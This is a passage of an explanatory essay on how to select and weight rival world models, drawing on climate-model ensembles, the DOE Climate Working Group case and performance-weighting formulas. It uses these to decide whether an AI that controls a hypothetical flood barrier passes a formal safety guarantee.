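But SSHAC gives outsiders very little say. The sponsor, often a company that needs a licence, pays for the study and appoints the evaluators. People who live near the plant have no role. "Defensible" is a yes-or-no standard, so whoever applies it takes on the inductive risk that Rudner described. The IPCC does better on these points, with open nominations, registered reviewers and published replies.

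### The Climate Working Group

In late March 2025 the US Energy Secretary, Chris Wright, who had previously run a fracking services company, phoned the climate scientist Roy Spencer and asked him to contribute to a study. Judith Curry, John Christy and Steven Koonin received similar calls, according to *How Chris Wright recruited a team to upend climate science* (Storrow, 2025). The economist Ross McKitrick was the fifth member of what became the Climate Working Group. All five were well known for questioning how dangerous climate change is. Four had been on a list of sceptics that the Heartland Institute, a conservative think tank, sent to the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) in 2017.

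Wright wrote that he had picked a "diverse team of independent experts" for their rigour and honesty, and that he exerted no control over their conclusions. Curry (2025), who quotes this explanation, says the group had little time, so it covered the topics it thought most relevant to US policy, and that its members' expertise also influenced the choice of topics. Each member approved the text line by line. This resembles the IPCC's method, except that the five authors approved their own text. Eight scientists and administrators at the Energy Department reviewed the draft before publication.

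The 141-page report appeared on July 29, 2025, timed to coincide with an EPA proposal to withdraw the *endangerment finding*, the agency's 2009 conclusion that greenhouse gases endanger public health and welfare. US climate regulation is based on that finding. Storrow counted 16 citations of the report in the proposal.

More than 85 climate scientists used the 30-day comment period to write a review of over 400 pages. Dessler and Kopp (2025) summarised their objections in *Climate Experts' Review of the DOE Climate Working Group Report*. The reviewers accused the working group of selective citation, cherry-picked data and faulty statistics. They also thought that five people could not have the expertise needed for every topic, and gave the report's incorrect definition of relative sea-level change as an example. Nearly 11% of the report's citations were to its own authors' work, compared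 with an average of 2.4% in the IPCC's 2021 volume. That is about what one would expect when a small group reviews a field in which it is a minority, and it does not show that the cited work is wrong.

Zeke Hausfather, a climate scientist, complained that the report had taken one figure from the supplement to his paper on old climate models and ignored the paper's conclusion that the models had performed well. Curry told Storrow that the charge of cherry-picking was "rather bizarre". She argued that the group had written about issues that earlier assessments left out, and that those assessments were arguably cherry-picked too.

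Curry also complains that the earlier assessments' authors ignored comments from people like her. If they did, that is a serious fault, because a right to challenge does little good when nobody has to reply. Dessler and Kopp point to the US National Climate Assessment, whose independent editors make sure the authors publish a written answer to every substantive comment. That may not satisfy Curry, since authors can answer a comment without acting on it. By then, however, the White House had dismissed the more than 400 scientists writing the next one, as the Los Angeles Times' *Trump administration’s climate skepticism effort violated federal law, judge rules* (2026) reports.

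The critics had organised themselves, and nobody had checked them for balance either. This matters less than it might seem, because anyone may challenge a model and the challenge can be judged on its arguments. People who choose a model on behalf of the public, however, need some authority to do so.

### What the court decided

The Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972 governs how US agencies take outside advice. It requires advisory committees to hold open meetings, make their records available and have a fairly balanced membership. In August 2025 the Environmental Defense Fund and the Union of Concerned Scientists sued under this law. The government replied that the working group was exempt because Wright had assembled it merely to exchange facts or information. The Climate Litigation Database's *Environmental Defense Fund, Inc. v. Wright* records that Judge William Young rejected this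 defence on September 17, but declined to order the immediate release of the group's records because the plaintiffs had not shown irreparable harm. He ordered the release in December.

On January 30, 2026, the court entered a judgment declaring that the Energy Department's group had violated the law's rules on open meetings, open records and fair balance, according to the Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program's summary. The judge considered that disclosing the records had repaired the harm from withholding them. He also dismissed the EPA from the case because he found no persuasive evidence that anyone outside the Energy Department had broken this law.

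The records cast doubt on the group's independence. The Environmental Defense Fund's *Court Rules Trump Administration’s Secret “Climate Working Group” Violated Federal Law* (2026) quotes an April 2025 email in which a department official told the members that their "exact charge" was to update the science relevant to the EPA's endangerment decision. Curry had said in an interview that nobody instructed them to address issues related to the endangerment finding. The organisation was a plaintiff and selected the quotations, though the emails are the government's own. Without the lawsuit, outsiders would have had only the members' and the Secretary's accounts of how the group had worked.

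By then the department had disbanded the group. The EPA withdrew the endangerment finding anyway in February 2026, mainly on the legal ground that it had no authority to regulate greenhouse gases. According to Akin Gump's *EPA’s Rescission of GHG Endangerment Finding Sets Up a High‑Stakes Legal Fight* (2026), the agency said it no longer relied on the report "in light of concerns raised by some commenters". States, cities and campaign groups have challenged the withdrawal in court. The group's members have carried on without the department. Dessler (2026) wrote in November, in *The Fix Is Still In*, that one of them had told him about a revised report responding to the criticism. He expects the revision to be a sham unless they answer the critics point by point, as authors do in peer review.

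The court ruled on how Wright had formed and run the group, not on the climate science, so the process would have been unlawful even if the five had been right about everything. The ruling also came six months after the EPA had used the report in its proposal. Residents would need the records and the right to challenge before the AI takes over the barrier, because a late ruling can lead an agency to reopen a proposal but cannot undo a flood.

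### What ARIA asked people to deliberate about

ARIA recognised early that its programme needed public input. In October 2024 it offered £3.4 million to between two and six teams from the social sciences, law and related fields, for up to 18 months of work. It wanted ways for diverse groups to deliberate about safety specifications and acceptable risk thresholds, and bargaining methods for people who could not reconcile their goals and risk tolerances. It also asked how to elicit *societal risk curves*, which plot how often accidents occur against how many people they kill. These curves are common in nuclear safety and aviation.

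All of these concern what people want or will tolerate. The call assigned world models to a different part of the programme, which was to build tools that "help domain experts develop and refine" them. It left room for other proposals and suggested that the teams might collaborate with those building the modelling software. But it did not list disputes between experts over the world model among its open problems, or include the question of who should choose the experts.

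ARIA funded six teams. Their projects include "Aggregating Safety Preferences for AI Systems", led by Markus Brill at the University of Warwick, and "Deliberative AI Specifications and Infrastructure", led by Aviv Ovadya at the AI & Democracy Foundation. Others concern AI that follows the law, the governance of AI laboratories, and verifying safety without giving up privacy. The closest to this problem is "Field Building for Better Formal Models of Society", by Joe Edelman and Ryan Lowe of the Meaning Alignment Institute. Better models of society could help where a dispute is about human behaviour, but judging by their titles, none of the six projects is about choosing between rival world models.

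ARIA's division of labour is sensible up to a point, since residents know how a flood would harm them and glaciologists know about ice, but it assumes that the experts can settle the world model among themselves. In *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence*, Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz (2021) count a system's model of its environment as part of its specification, along with its goals and sensors, and argue that mathematics alone cannot settle what makes that specification safe. They want developers to give the people affected ways to help shape the criteria, and they treat dissent as useful feedback that a specification may need to change. Their view fits better with inductive risk, because leaving out model C is partly a decision about which error to risk, though the public should not vote on how ice behaves.

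### Who should choose

A developer should be free to propose a world model and argue for it, but should not make the final decision, because it knows the system best but also has the strongest interest in a lenient model. For example, Boeing's own safety assessment of the 737 MAX assumed that pilots would react quickly and correctly if a new flight-control function pushed the nose down by mistake. This assumption was in effect a small world model of human behaviour. After two crashes that killed 346 people, the US National Transportation Safety Board found that Boeing had not tested the assumption against the many simultaneous alerts that such a fault can set off. The board's report, *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process and the Effects of Multiple Alerts and Indications on Pilot Performance* (2019), recommended changes to how manufacturers make such assumptions.

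A regulator has legal authority, and people can take it to court. But it may lack the expertise, and it answers to politicians who may want a particular result. A public official can also pick experts as selectively as any company, as happened with the Climate Working Group.

An independent panel is better placed to judge the models, especially if it separates proponents from evaluators. But somebody has to appoint the panel, so the problem becomes who chooses its members. It would help to open nominations, publish the reasons for each appointment, and consider any record of how well candidates have judged questions with known answers.

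In a citizens' assembly, randomly selected members of the public hear evidence and make recommendations. Climate Assembly UK, commissioned by House of Commons committees, brought together 108 people in 2020 to discuss how the country should reach net zero emissions. Its members could ask the speakers anything, but a small group of expert leads had helped decide who would speak. An assembly asked to choose between models A, B and C would depend on its advisers in the same way. An assembly is much better suited to judging how bad it would be to ignore a correct warning or to act on a false one.

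For the barrier, the best arrangement probably gives each of the four a part. The regulator would call for nominations and appoint the evaluators. The developer and the three modelling teams would argue their cases to them. An assembly of residents and of the taxpayers who would pay for higher walls would decide how much evidence a model needs before the guarantee must account for it. It should decide this before the verifier produces any bounds, so that nobody can adjust the standard to get the verdict they want. The evaluators would apply that standard and publish their reasons, and the regulator would make the decision and defend it in court if necessary. This would be slow, and excessive for a low-stakes system.

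A fair procedure for choosing models and experts doesn't make the chosen models true. Hundreds of scientists followed the IPCC's rules, and its 2007 range still left out the possibility that matters most to the barrier. A good procedure can improve the odds, because people who disagree with a model are the most likely to find its mistakes, and the procedure settles in advance who has to reply to them. But it can't supply evidence about the ice. If model C turns out to be right, the residents will be flooded even if the regulator followed a fair process when it certified the barrier under models A and B.

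## Assembling the rival models

The barrier's evaluators can choose only from the models they are given. If nobody had proposed model C, the AI would have passed under every model on the list, whatever their weights. Assembling the list therefore needs as much care as setting the weights, and has to be done first.

### Why keep several models

One alternative to a list is a single model with everything in it. *The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology* (1966), by the biologist Richard Levins, considers this option. A faithful model of several species evolving together might need 100 simultaneous equations and hundreds of measured quantities, some of which would each take a lifetime to measure. The equations would exceed the capacity of even good computers, and if a computer did solve them, nobody could make sense of the answer. Computers have improved enormously since 1966, but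 the measurements are still a problem. For example, nobody can drill across an entire ice sheet to find out how slippery the ground beneath it is.

So modellers have to simplify, and Levins thought they could not maximise generality, realism and precision all at once. Many fishery biologists gave up generality, measuring what mattered for one kind of fish over a short period and making exact predictions about it. Physicists who moved into biology tended to give up realism, writing precise equations for predators and prey that left out time lags, much as they would leave out friction. Levins preferred to give up precision, and his models predicted only that one quantity would be larger than another. A verifier needs numbers, so such a model cannot serve as the barrier's world model, but it could show whether an effect raises or lowers the risk.

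The biologist Steven Orzack and the philosopher Elliott Sober objected in *A Critical Assessment of Levins's The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology* (1993) that some changes improve a model in all three respects. Levins agreed in *A Response to Orzack and Sober* (1993) that this is possible, especially for a poor model. The trade-off matters once a model is good enough that any further gain in one respect means a loss in another.

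Philosophers have reached similar conclusions. Ronald Giere, in *Scientific Perspectivism* (2006), compared models to maps, which show some features of a place and leave out others depending on their purpose. Helen Longino, in *Studying Human Behavior* (2013), examined research on aggression and sexual orientation and found that each approach divides up the possible causes differently and treats as background what another investigates. In her view, no single approach could absorb the rest.

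If every model is partial, evaluators need a way to tell useful models from useless ones. Wendy Parker, in *Model Evaluation* (2020), proposed judging a model by its *adequacy for purpose*, meaning whether particular people can use it in their circumstances for a particular task, rather than by how closely it resembles the world overall. In Levins's example from genetics, early models assumed a constant environment, which was realistic enough for asking whether weak natural selection could change a population but useless for asking whether a population can keep up with a changing environment.

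The barrier is meant to limit the chance of a flood within 20 years. A model that smooths out storm surges would be inadequate for that purpose, even if it predicted the average sea level in 2200 very accurately. A model that gets summer rainfall wrong might still be adequate.

### When the models contradict each other

Partial models can coexist when they describe different things, such as the tides and the gates. But models A and C cannot both be right, because they disagree about how fast the same ice can collapse in the same 20 years. Margaret Morrison raised this objection to Giere's view in *One Phenomenon, Many Models* (2011). Physicists have about 30 models of the atomic nucleus. One treats it as a drop of liquid, and another as separate particles moving in shells. Morrison argued that calling each model a perspective only redescribes the problem, since physicists still want to know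 what a nucleus is like.

Pluralism can also keep weak models on the list. A team could excuse almost any failure by citing Levins's remark that all models are both true and false. Parker's standard offers some protection, because a model doesn't belong on the list if its team cannot say what it is adequate for.

Morrison's objection seems right about the ice, but it doesn't shorten the list. The evaluators should keep both A and C because nobody yet knows which is wrong, and drop the wrong one as soon as somebody finds out. This pluralism is more modest than Longino's, but it is enough for a safety guarantee.

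### What agreement is worth

One way to compare rival models is to count how many fall on each side of a question, as climate scientists have done on maps. Following a convention from the IPCC's 2007 report, Power and colleagues (2012) shaded areas where at least 66% of models agreed on whether rainfall would increase or decrease, and put dots where at least 90% did. Their map differed slightly from that of the IPCC, which had counted several runs of some models.

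Levins gave the best-known argument for treating agreement among models as evidence. Every model contains false simplifications, so a result may depend on them instead of on anything real. Modellers can check this by using several models that share one biological assumption but simplify in different ways. If all of them lead to the same result, it probably doesn't depend on any one simplification.

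Levins used three different models to support the claim that species in an uncertain environment evolve to tolerate a wider range of conditions. He also considered the claim that species able to multiply faster have smaller populations on average. This follows from a standard growth equation, but adding one term for extra losses to predators can reverse it. Levins concluded that nobody could assert the claim as a fact about nature.

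Orzack and Sober replied that if people know at least one of the models is true, and every model implies the same result, the result must be true. The agreement proves nothing if people know that all the models are false. It also proves nothing if they don't know whether any of the models is true, which is the usual situation.

Levins answered that his models were only partly false. Each combines a shared core, C, with its own simplifications, V₁, V₂ and so on. If C and V₁ together imply a result R, C and V₂ also imply it, and so does C with every other admissible simplification, then C implies R whichever simplification holds:

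(C and V₁) or (C and V₂) or … = C and (V₁ or V₂ or …), which implies R.

Nobody can try every alternative, but the wider the range modellers try, the more confident they can be that R follows from the core C. This argument is valid, but it supports only the link between C and R. Suppose models A and B both assume that tall ice cliffs do not collapse under their own weight. Their agreement suggests that the low flood risk follows from this assumption, but only evidence about ice can show whether the assumption is true.

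Harris (2021), in *The epistemic value of independent lies*, explains why agreement among models seems more impressive than it is. If several scales from different manufacturers all show that someone weighs 300 pounds, it would be a remarkable coincidence if the person weighed anything else, because the person's weight causes the readings and the scales are unlikely to share a fault. But the future of an ice sheet does not cause a computer model's output, so even if the models' shared conclusion is true, its truth does not explain why they reached it, unless there is a separate reason to think the models are adequate for the question.

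The dispute continues. In 2025 McLoone, Orzack and Sober argued that existing defences of agreement among models treat a logical truth as if it were evidence. Lehtinen, in *Inferential rules for confirmatory robustness*, replies that real modellers do not know in advance what their assumptions imply. When they derive a familiar result without an assumption that had seemed necessary, they can reasonably become more confident that the result depends on the models' shared core. Lehtinen accepts that this is not new evidence about the world and that support for the result also requires evidence for the core, which narrows the disagreement.

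Parker had applied these questions to climate projections in *When Climate Models Agree* (2011). Agreement would show that a prediction is likely to be true if, for example, there were good reason to think at least one of the models was right about it, or if the models' agreed predictions had a good record. Parker found that the climate models of the time did not meet such conditions for interesting predictions about the future, and called the findings "disappointing". The case for global warming also rests on basic physics and measurements, so these findings do not refute it. The philosopher Corey Dethier blames the reliance on agreement rather than the models, and expects other ways of using them to be more informative. The component-replacement test is one such way, because it finds the assumption that changes the risk bound instead of counting how many models agree.

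### Where climate ensembles come from

An *ensemble* is a collection of models of the same thing that people run or compare together. Most of the climate models used by the IPCC come from the Coupled Model Intercomparison Project, or CMIP, which gathers simulations from modelling centres around the world. Centres volunteer their models, and nobody selects the models to cover the range of plausible views. Climate scientists call the result an *ensemble of opportunity*.

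Many of the models are related. Centres often copy another centre's code, change part of it and rename the result, so an outsider may take it for an independent model. *Model dependence in multi-model climate ensembles* (Abramowitz, Herger and colleagues, 2019) adds that research groups also share literature, ideas about how to represent physical processes, and the data they use to evaluate their models.

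Masson and Knutti (2011), in *Climate model genealogy*, showed that these relationships are visible in the models' output. They grouped models by the similarity of their temperature or rainfall patterns. Models strongly resembled one another if they came from the same institution, used versions of the same atmospheric component, or were successive versions of one model. Knutti, Masson and Gettelman (2013), in *Climate model genealogy: Generation CMIP5 and how we got there*, found that the next generation of models matched observations better, but that most were still closely tied to their predecessors.

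Tracing the history of the code can also show how models are related. Kuma, Bender and Jönsson (2023), in *Climate Model Code Genealogy and its Relation to Climate Feedbacks and Sensitivity*, did this for 167 models, 114 of which had taken part in CMIP, and identified 12 main families. In a 2022 draft, they reported that the three best-represented families supplied about 70% of the model runs in CMIP's sixth round, up from about half in the third and fifth. The largest family descends from an American model with public source code, and the next largest from a European one that many centres are licensed to use. The number of models descended from an earlier one may therefore depend as much on its licence as on its physics.

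Shared ancestry among models can affect the results. The average estimate of how much the planet warms when carbon dioxide doubles rose by 0.47°C between the fifth and sixth rounds. When Kuma and colleagues weighted the models by ancestry, the increase shrank to 0.06°C. Some other differences between the rounds grew under the same weighting, so ancestry is probably not the whole explanation.

Two teams may produce similar output because both are close to the truth, so similar output does not prove that their models share ancestry. Shared ancestry can also be hard to see in the output. Remmers and colleagues (2020) built a set of water-flow models whose ancestry they knew exactly, and could not fully reconstruct it from the output. Evaluators who want to know how models are related will have to ask the people who built them.

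### Counting the independent models

Statisticians can express dependence as an *effective number* of models, the number of fully independent ones that would be as informative as the actual set. In the simplest case, *n* models have errors of the same typical size, and the average correlation between any two models' errors is ρ, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. The average of the *n* models is then as accurate as the average of this many independent ones:

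effective number = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

Pennell and Reichler (2011) compared the errors of 24 models from CMIP's third round and estimated that they were equivalent to only about eight independent models. Their method was more elaborate than the simple formula, but in that formula a correlation of just 0.09 is enough to give the same result. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of models would be equivalent to fewer than 12 independent ones.

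An effective number is useful for showing why a simple count of models can mislead, but evaluators should not rely on it too heavily. It describes errors that people can measure, such as those in simulations of past temperatures. Models with unrelated errors about the past could still share a mistake about the collapse of ice that no past observation would reveal.

### Designing an ensemble on purpose

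Scientists can build a set of models that deliberately varies the disputed assumptions, instead of collecting whatever models exist. In *Uncertainty in predictions of the climate response to rising levels of greenhouse gases*, Stainforth and colleagues (2005) ran more than 2,000 simulations of one climate model on volunteers' home computers, with different settings for six uncertain quantities. The warming from doubled carbon dioxide ranged from less than 2°C to more than 11°C, a much wider range than CMIP's, although every version had the same basic structure. Remmers and colleagues varied the structure too, by combining interchangeable parts to build their set of models.

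For the barrier, the evaluators could pick three disputed assumptions: whether tall ice cliffs collapse, how quickly warm seawater melts the ice from below, and how easily the ice slides over the ground. Combining two versions of each would give eight models. If the bound exceeded 1% in exactly the four models with collapsing cliffs, cliff collapse would be the assumption to argue about. Existing models rarely allow such a clear conclusion, because they differ from one another in dozens of ways at once.

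The people who design the ensemble still choose what to vary and by how much, so the proportion of models that pass is not the probability that the barrier is safe. If four of the eight pass, adding a fourth assumption or a third version of the first could change that proportion.

### Rules for getting on the list

If the list of models for the barrier has no entry rules, someone could easily manipulate it. If A, B and C each get equal weight, their average bound is (0.2% + 0.6% + 5%) / 3, or about 1.93%, and the AI fails. If the team behind A then submits two near-copies of its model, each also with a bound of 0.2%, the average of the five falls to 1.24%, although nobody has learned anything new about the ice. With four near-copies, it falls to 0.94% and the AI passes. An opponent of the barrier could use copies of C to push the average up. Now that language models can draft world models,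 copies take almost no effort to make.

The evaluators should publish the purpose of the list of rival models, including the harm, place and period it covers, before they invite submissions. Each team would have to explain why its model is adequate for that purpose. The list should close before the verifier produces any bounds, and reopen only for new evidence or a newly discovered omission.

Every model should also have to pass some minimum tests. *How to judge a model beauty contest?*, a post on the climate blog Metamodel, recommends requiring an adequate score on several measures instead of ranking models on one. Developers adjust their models to do well on whatever people measure, but they gain little from adjusting a model further once it passes. For the barrier, the tests might include reproducing the local tide-gauge record and the ice loss that satellites have measured.

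The tests must not exclude a model because of its prediction on the disputed question. The Metamodel post discusses a proposal to screen out climate models whose predicted warming falls outside a range scientists already judged likely. It accepts this as a temporary fix but calls it worrying, partly because the physics-based models would no longer be predicting global temperature. A rule that removed every model with a high risk of flooding would be far worse, because it would certify the barrier by definition.

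Minimum tests can only remove models, so somebody also has to look for missing ones. The evaluators could pay a separate team to find or build the dissenting model with the best evidence. A model of rapid ice flow, for example, could have filled the gap in the IPCC's 2007 sea-level range. The dissenting model would have to pass the same tests as the others. If the team finds a plausible mechanism that nobody has modelled, the evaluators should record the gap.

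Finally, each team should disclose its model's ancestry: where the code came from, which data the developers used to adjust it and, if a language model wrote any of it, which one and with what instructions. The evaluators could then treat A and its near-copies as one entry, which would bring the average back to 1.93%. (Some weighting formulas reduce the influence of near-copies automatically.)

Disclosure will not settle every case. Models A and B share much of their code but differ on the ice. If the evaluators counted them as one family with half the total weight, the average would rise to 2.7%. Since the dispute is about ice, whether A and B share an ice component matters more than how much code they share overall. If their ice components were written separately and from different data, they should be listed separately.

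## Weighting models by how well they match observations

Once the list of rival models is final, the barrier's evaluators have to decide how much influence each model gets. They could weight every model equally, but the main alternative is *performance weighting*, which gives more influence to models that performed better on questions with known answers. For models of the sea and the ice, those answers are past observations. Climate scientists argued about this choice for years before the IPCC stopped using equal weights for its global temperature projections in 2021.

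### One model, one vote

Until then, the IPCC had mostly used the average of the available climate models as its best estimate and their spread as the uncertainty. Critics call this *model democracy*. In *A climate model projection weighting scheme accounting for performance and interdependence*, Knutti, Sedláček and colleagues (2017) write that this approach assumes the models are fairly independent, equally plausible and scattered around the truth, and that their spread matches the real uncertainty. They think none of these assumptions is strictly true. Some models share code, some match the observed climate much worse than others, and all of them may leave out the same process.

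Equal counting lasted partly because nobody could agree on a better method, and partly because some people thought it improper to exclude any model from an international assessment. It also did little harm to projections of global temperature. *Climate sensitivity* is how much the planet eventually warms if the carbon dioxide in the air doubles. The IPCC's fifth assessment, in 2013, put it at 1.5 to 4.5°C, and the models of the time gave values from 2.1 to 4.6°C. In *#NotAllModels* (2021), the climate scientist Gavin Schmidt calls this match a coincidence that made the flaws of equal counting unimportant in practice.

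### Hot models

The coincidence ended with the sixth round of CMIP, which supplied the models for the IPCC's sixth assessment. Schmidt counted 50 models, of which only 23 had a sensitivity between 2.5 and 4°C, the range the IPCC now considered likely, and eight had a sensitivity above 5°C. More than a quarter of the new models were more sensitive than any in the previous round, according to Zeke Hausfather and his co-authors in Carbon Brief's *How climate scientists should handle 'hot models'* (2022). Climate scientists call the most sensitive ones *hot models*.

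The eight hot models run hot largely because their clouds, particularly over the Southern Ocean, amplify warming more than clouds did in older models. Most came from highly respected centres, and Schmidt says they reproduce the average present-day climate very well. But the hottest models reproduced the temperature record poorly, and those tested on the last ice age had trouble with that too. Whether a hot model counts as good therefore depends on which observations people compare it with.

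The developers of at least one hot model had also adjusted it to match the historical warming trend, so its agreement with that trend is weak evidence. *Challenges in combining projections from multiple climate models*, a 2010 paper by Knutti and others, had already warned that scientists were using the same data to build, judge and weight models.

### How the IPCC assessed future warming

In its sixth assessment, the IPCC had good reasons to distrust the plain average of the new models. In a 2020 review, Sherwood and colleagues combined temperature records, evidence of the Earth's distant climate and studies of individual physical processes, and put the likely sensitivity at 2.6 to 4.1°C. The IPCC used evidence of this kind to produce a new sort of projection, which it called *assessed global warming*.

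They averaged the results of three studies that had each weighted the new models by their agreement with observed global temperatures. They then tuned an *emulator*, a much simpler model that imitates the global results of complex ones, to the latest evidence on sensitivity, and combined its output with this average. The IPCC had used emulators since its first report. *The IPCC Sixth Assessment Report WGIII climate assessment of mitigation pathways* (Kikstra, Nicholls and colleagues, 2022) explains that, for the sixth report, the IPCC calibrated them to reproduce past warming, the complex models' projections for standard scenarios, and its own ranges for key physical quantities. An emulator can therefore represent a body of evidence that no single complex model fits.

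The IPCC's assessed warming by 2100 was 0.2 to 0.7°C lower than the plain average of the models, depending on the emissions scenario. Humphrey, Merrifield and Knutti (2023) note in *Is your ensemble of CMIP6 models consistent with IPCC AR6?* that this gap was not large enough to matter in any earlier IPCC report.

The method produced only global averages, and other researchers could not easily repeat it. Anyone studying local rainfall or heatwaves still had to use the raw models, including the hot ones.

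For such questions, the IPCC also used *global warming levels*. It looked at what each model predicts when its simulated world has warmed by, say, 2°C, rather than what it predicts for 2100. A hot model reaches 2°C too early, but its rainfall predictions for that level of warming may still be useful. The barrier's evaluators could similarly ask how likely a flood is at a given sea level and treat the speed of the rise as a separate question. This would let them use model C's storm surge predictions even if they doubted its ice predictions. They would still have to judge the ice predictions, because a guarantee for 20 years depends on when the sea rises as well as on what happens once it has.

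### Screening models out

Hausfather and four co-authors proposed a simpler remedy in a 2022 comment in *Nature*. Researchers would drop every model whose *transient climate response* falls outside the IPCC's likely range of 1.4 to 2.2°C. This response is the warming reached when gradually increasing carbon dioxide has doubled. The screen discards about 40% of the models, and the average of the rest comes close to the IPCC's assessed warming. A screen on long-term sensitivity works similarly but discards 60%.

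They wanted to keep the hot models. In the Carbon Brief article, they give more than a 5% chance that the sensitivity exceeds 5°C, and they recommend the hot models for studying unlikely outcomes with severe effects. They objected that there were too many hot models, which pushed the average up. They also acknowledged that screening loses information unrelated to sensitivity. For example, models disagree widely about future drought in southwestern North America, but mostly for reasons other than sensitivity.

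A screen is a crude form of weighting in which every model counts fully or not at all. It keeps a model with a response of 2.2°C and drops one with 2.3°C, although the evidence hardly distinguishes them. Jiang, Shi and Raftery (2026), in *Estimating Climate Sensitivity Using Bayesian Model Averaging for CMIP Models*, describe an earlier method that avoids this by keeping all the models and adjusting their weights until the weighted set matches the IPCC's range of climate sensitivity. They object that the weights then reflect the IPCC's prior judgement rather than how well each model performed.

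In the barrier case, model C corresponds to the hot models. If the evaluators screened it out and weighted A and B equally, the average bound would be 0.4% and the AI would pass easily. But the specification concerns an event that should happen at most once in a hundred such 20-year periods. Hausfather and his co-authors recommend keeping the hot models for questions like this one, about unlikely outcomes with severe effects. Their screen was a sensible fix for estimates of the most likely warming, but it would be a poor basis for a safety guarantee.

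### A formula for fit and independence

Knutti and colleagues proposed a formula that lowers a model's weight gradually. It penalises a model for being far from the observations and for being close to other models. Before scaling, the weight of model *i* is

*w*ᵢ = exp(−(*D*ᵢ / σ_D)²) / (1 + Σ exp(−(*S*ᵢⱼ / σ_S)²)),

where exp(*x*) means the number 2.718… raised to the power *x*, and Σ adds up one term for every other model *j*. The user then scales the weights so that they sum to one.

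*D*ᵢ is the distance between model *i* and the observations, such as the typical difference between simulated and measured temperatures. The constant σ_D sets how quickly the numerator shrinks as that distance grows. The numerator is 1 for a model that matches the observations perfectly, 0.37 at a distance of σ_D, and 0.02 at 2σ_D.

*S*ᵢⱼ is the distance between models *i* and *j*, and σ_S sets how close two models have to be to count as similar. If no other model is nearby, the sum is almost zero, so the denominator is about 1 and has almost no effect. If there is one exact copy, the denominator is 2 and each of the two gets half the weight, so a team gains nothing by submitting copies of its model. The US government's Fourth National Climate Assessment had used similar weights for skill and independence, described in its *Model Weighting Strategy*.

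Suppose that models A, B and C lie at distances of 0.5, 0.6 and 1.3 from the observations, in units of σ_D. The numerators are 0.78, 0.70 and 0.18, which give weights of 0.47, 0.42 and 0.11 if the evaluators look at fit alone. The weighted average of the three bounds is then

0.47 × 0.2% + 0.42 × 0.6% + 0.11 × 5% ≈ 0.90%,

and the AI passes. Now suppose the evaluators also count A and B as near-copies, at a distance of 0.3 from each other and 2 from C, in units of σ_S. The denominators for A and B rise to 1.93, while the one for C is only 1.04. Model C's share grows to 0.19, the average rises to 1.26%, and the AI fails.

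| Method | Weights of A, B and C | Average bound | Within the 1% limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 1.93% | No |
| Screening out C | 0.50, 0.50, 0 | 0.40% | Yes |
| Fit only | 0.47, 0.42, 0.11 | 0.90% | Yes |
| Fit and independence | 0.43, 0.38, 0.19 | 1.26% | No |

Whether the AI passes depends almost entirely on model C's weight. If A and B share the remaining weight about equally, the AI passes only when C's weight is less than about 13%.

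The penalty for similarity is unfair if two models resemble each other only because both are close to the truth. Knutti and colleagues acknowledge this problem but found that it hardly affected their results, because duplicate models were much closer to one another than to the observations. The problem could change the verdict on the barrier, so the evaluators should check A's and B's disclosed ancestry before treating them as near-copies.

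### Setting the strength of the weights

Users of the formula must choose σ_D themselves. A large value gives the models nearly equal weights, and a small one gives almost all the weight to a few. Knutti and colleagues chose it with a *perfect-model test*. They treated one model as reality, weighted the others by how well they matched its simulated past, and checked whether its simulated future fell inside the 90% range of the weighted projections. They repeated this for each model in turn and looked for the smallest σ_D at which the range contained the simulated future about 90% of the time, because any smaller value would have made the projections overconfident.

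Knutti and colleagues tested this weighting on the Arctic sea ice that remains each September. Some models simulate almost no September ice today, and others simulate more in 2100 than satellites measure now, so weighting them equally is hard to justify. The researchers scored the models on the ice's average extent and trend, and on monthly temperatures and their year-to-year variation. The unweighted results had been inconclusive, but the weighted results pointed to an almost ice-free September by 2100 under moderate emissions.

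Sea ice suits the method because its past and future are physically linked. Dark water absorbs more sunlight than ice does, so a model in which this effect is strong loses ice faster in both the past and the future. But the observed trend also contains chance variation, and Knutti and colleagues warn against scoring models on the trend alone. Schmidt says the fifth assessment had only one projection that scientists had constrained with observations, which was also a projection of sea ice, and that it turned out to fit the past too closely.

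The test gave a σ_D of 0.37 for sea ice. When Knutti and colleagues used only one model per institution, it gave 0.57, which would make the ranges about 20% wider. They concluded that there is no objective way to set σ_D, though their findings on sea ice held up under different values.

The barrier's result is sensitive to σ_D. If σ_D is a quarter larger, the average when weighting by fit alone rises from 0.90% to 1.18% and the AI fails. If σ_D is a fifth smaller, the average when weighting by fit and independence drops from 1.26% to 0.83% and the AI passes. Both changes are smaller than the gap between the two values for sea ice. A perfect-model test would help little, because three models provide only three pretend realities and no such test can detect an error that all the models share.

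### What the weights did to the new models

*Reduced global warming from CMIP6 projections when weighting models by performance and independence* (Brunner, Pendergrass and colleagues, 2020) applied the formula to 33 models from CMIP's sixth round. With very high emissions, weighting lowered the models' average projected warming between 1995–2014 and the last two decades of this century from 4.1 to 3.7°C. It also narrowed the likely range by 13%, to 3.1–4.6°C. With low emissions, it lowered the average by only 0.1°C, to 1°C.

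The best-performing model received about four times the weight it would have had under equal weighting, and the three worst each received less than a twentieth of that equal weight. Every model with a transient response above 2.5°C received less than an equal share. Brunner and colleagues also tested the penalty for similarity by adding a duplicate of one model at a time. A model with no close relatives lost almost half its weight, as it should, while one with several relatives lost only about 20%, because the duplicate also reduced the relatives' weights.

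Brunner and colleagues' choice of measures shows how hard it is to score a model. In the models, the warming trend from 1980 to 2014 was the best guide to future warming. Liang and colleagues (2020), in *Climate Model Projections of 21st Century Global Warming*, likewise found that the trend from 1970 to 2014 correlates well with future warming. But Brunner and colleagues found that chance variation in the weather made the trend differ about as much between repeated runs of one model as between different models, so a model could score well by luck. They therefore gave the trend half the weight and the other half to patterns and variability in temperature and air pressure.

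To find out whether the weights improved predictions, Brunner and colleagues treated each of 27 models from the previous round in turn as reality. They left out that model's direct relatives when they weighted the new models. The weights typically improved predictive skill by 12 to 22%, depending on the scenario and the period. In about 15% of cases, however, the weights made the projections worse, by up to about 25%. In the worst case for very high emissions, the weights lowered the projected warming, but the model treated as reality warmed by more than the unweighted average.

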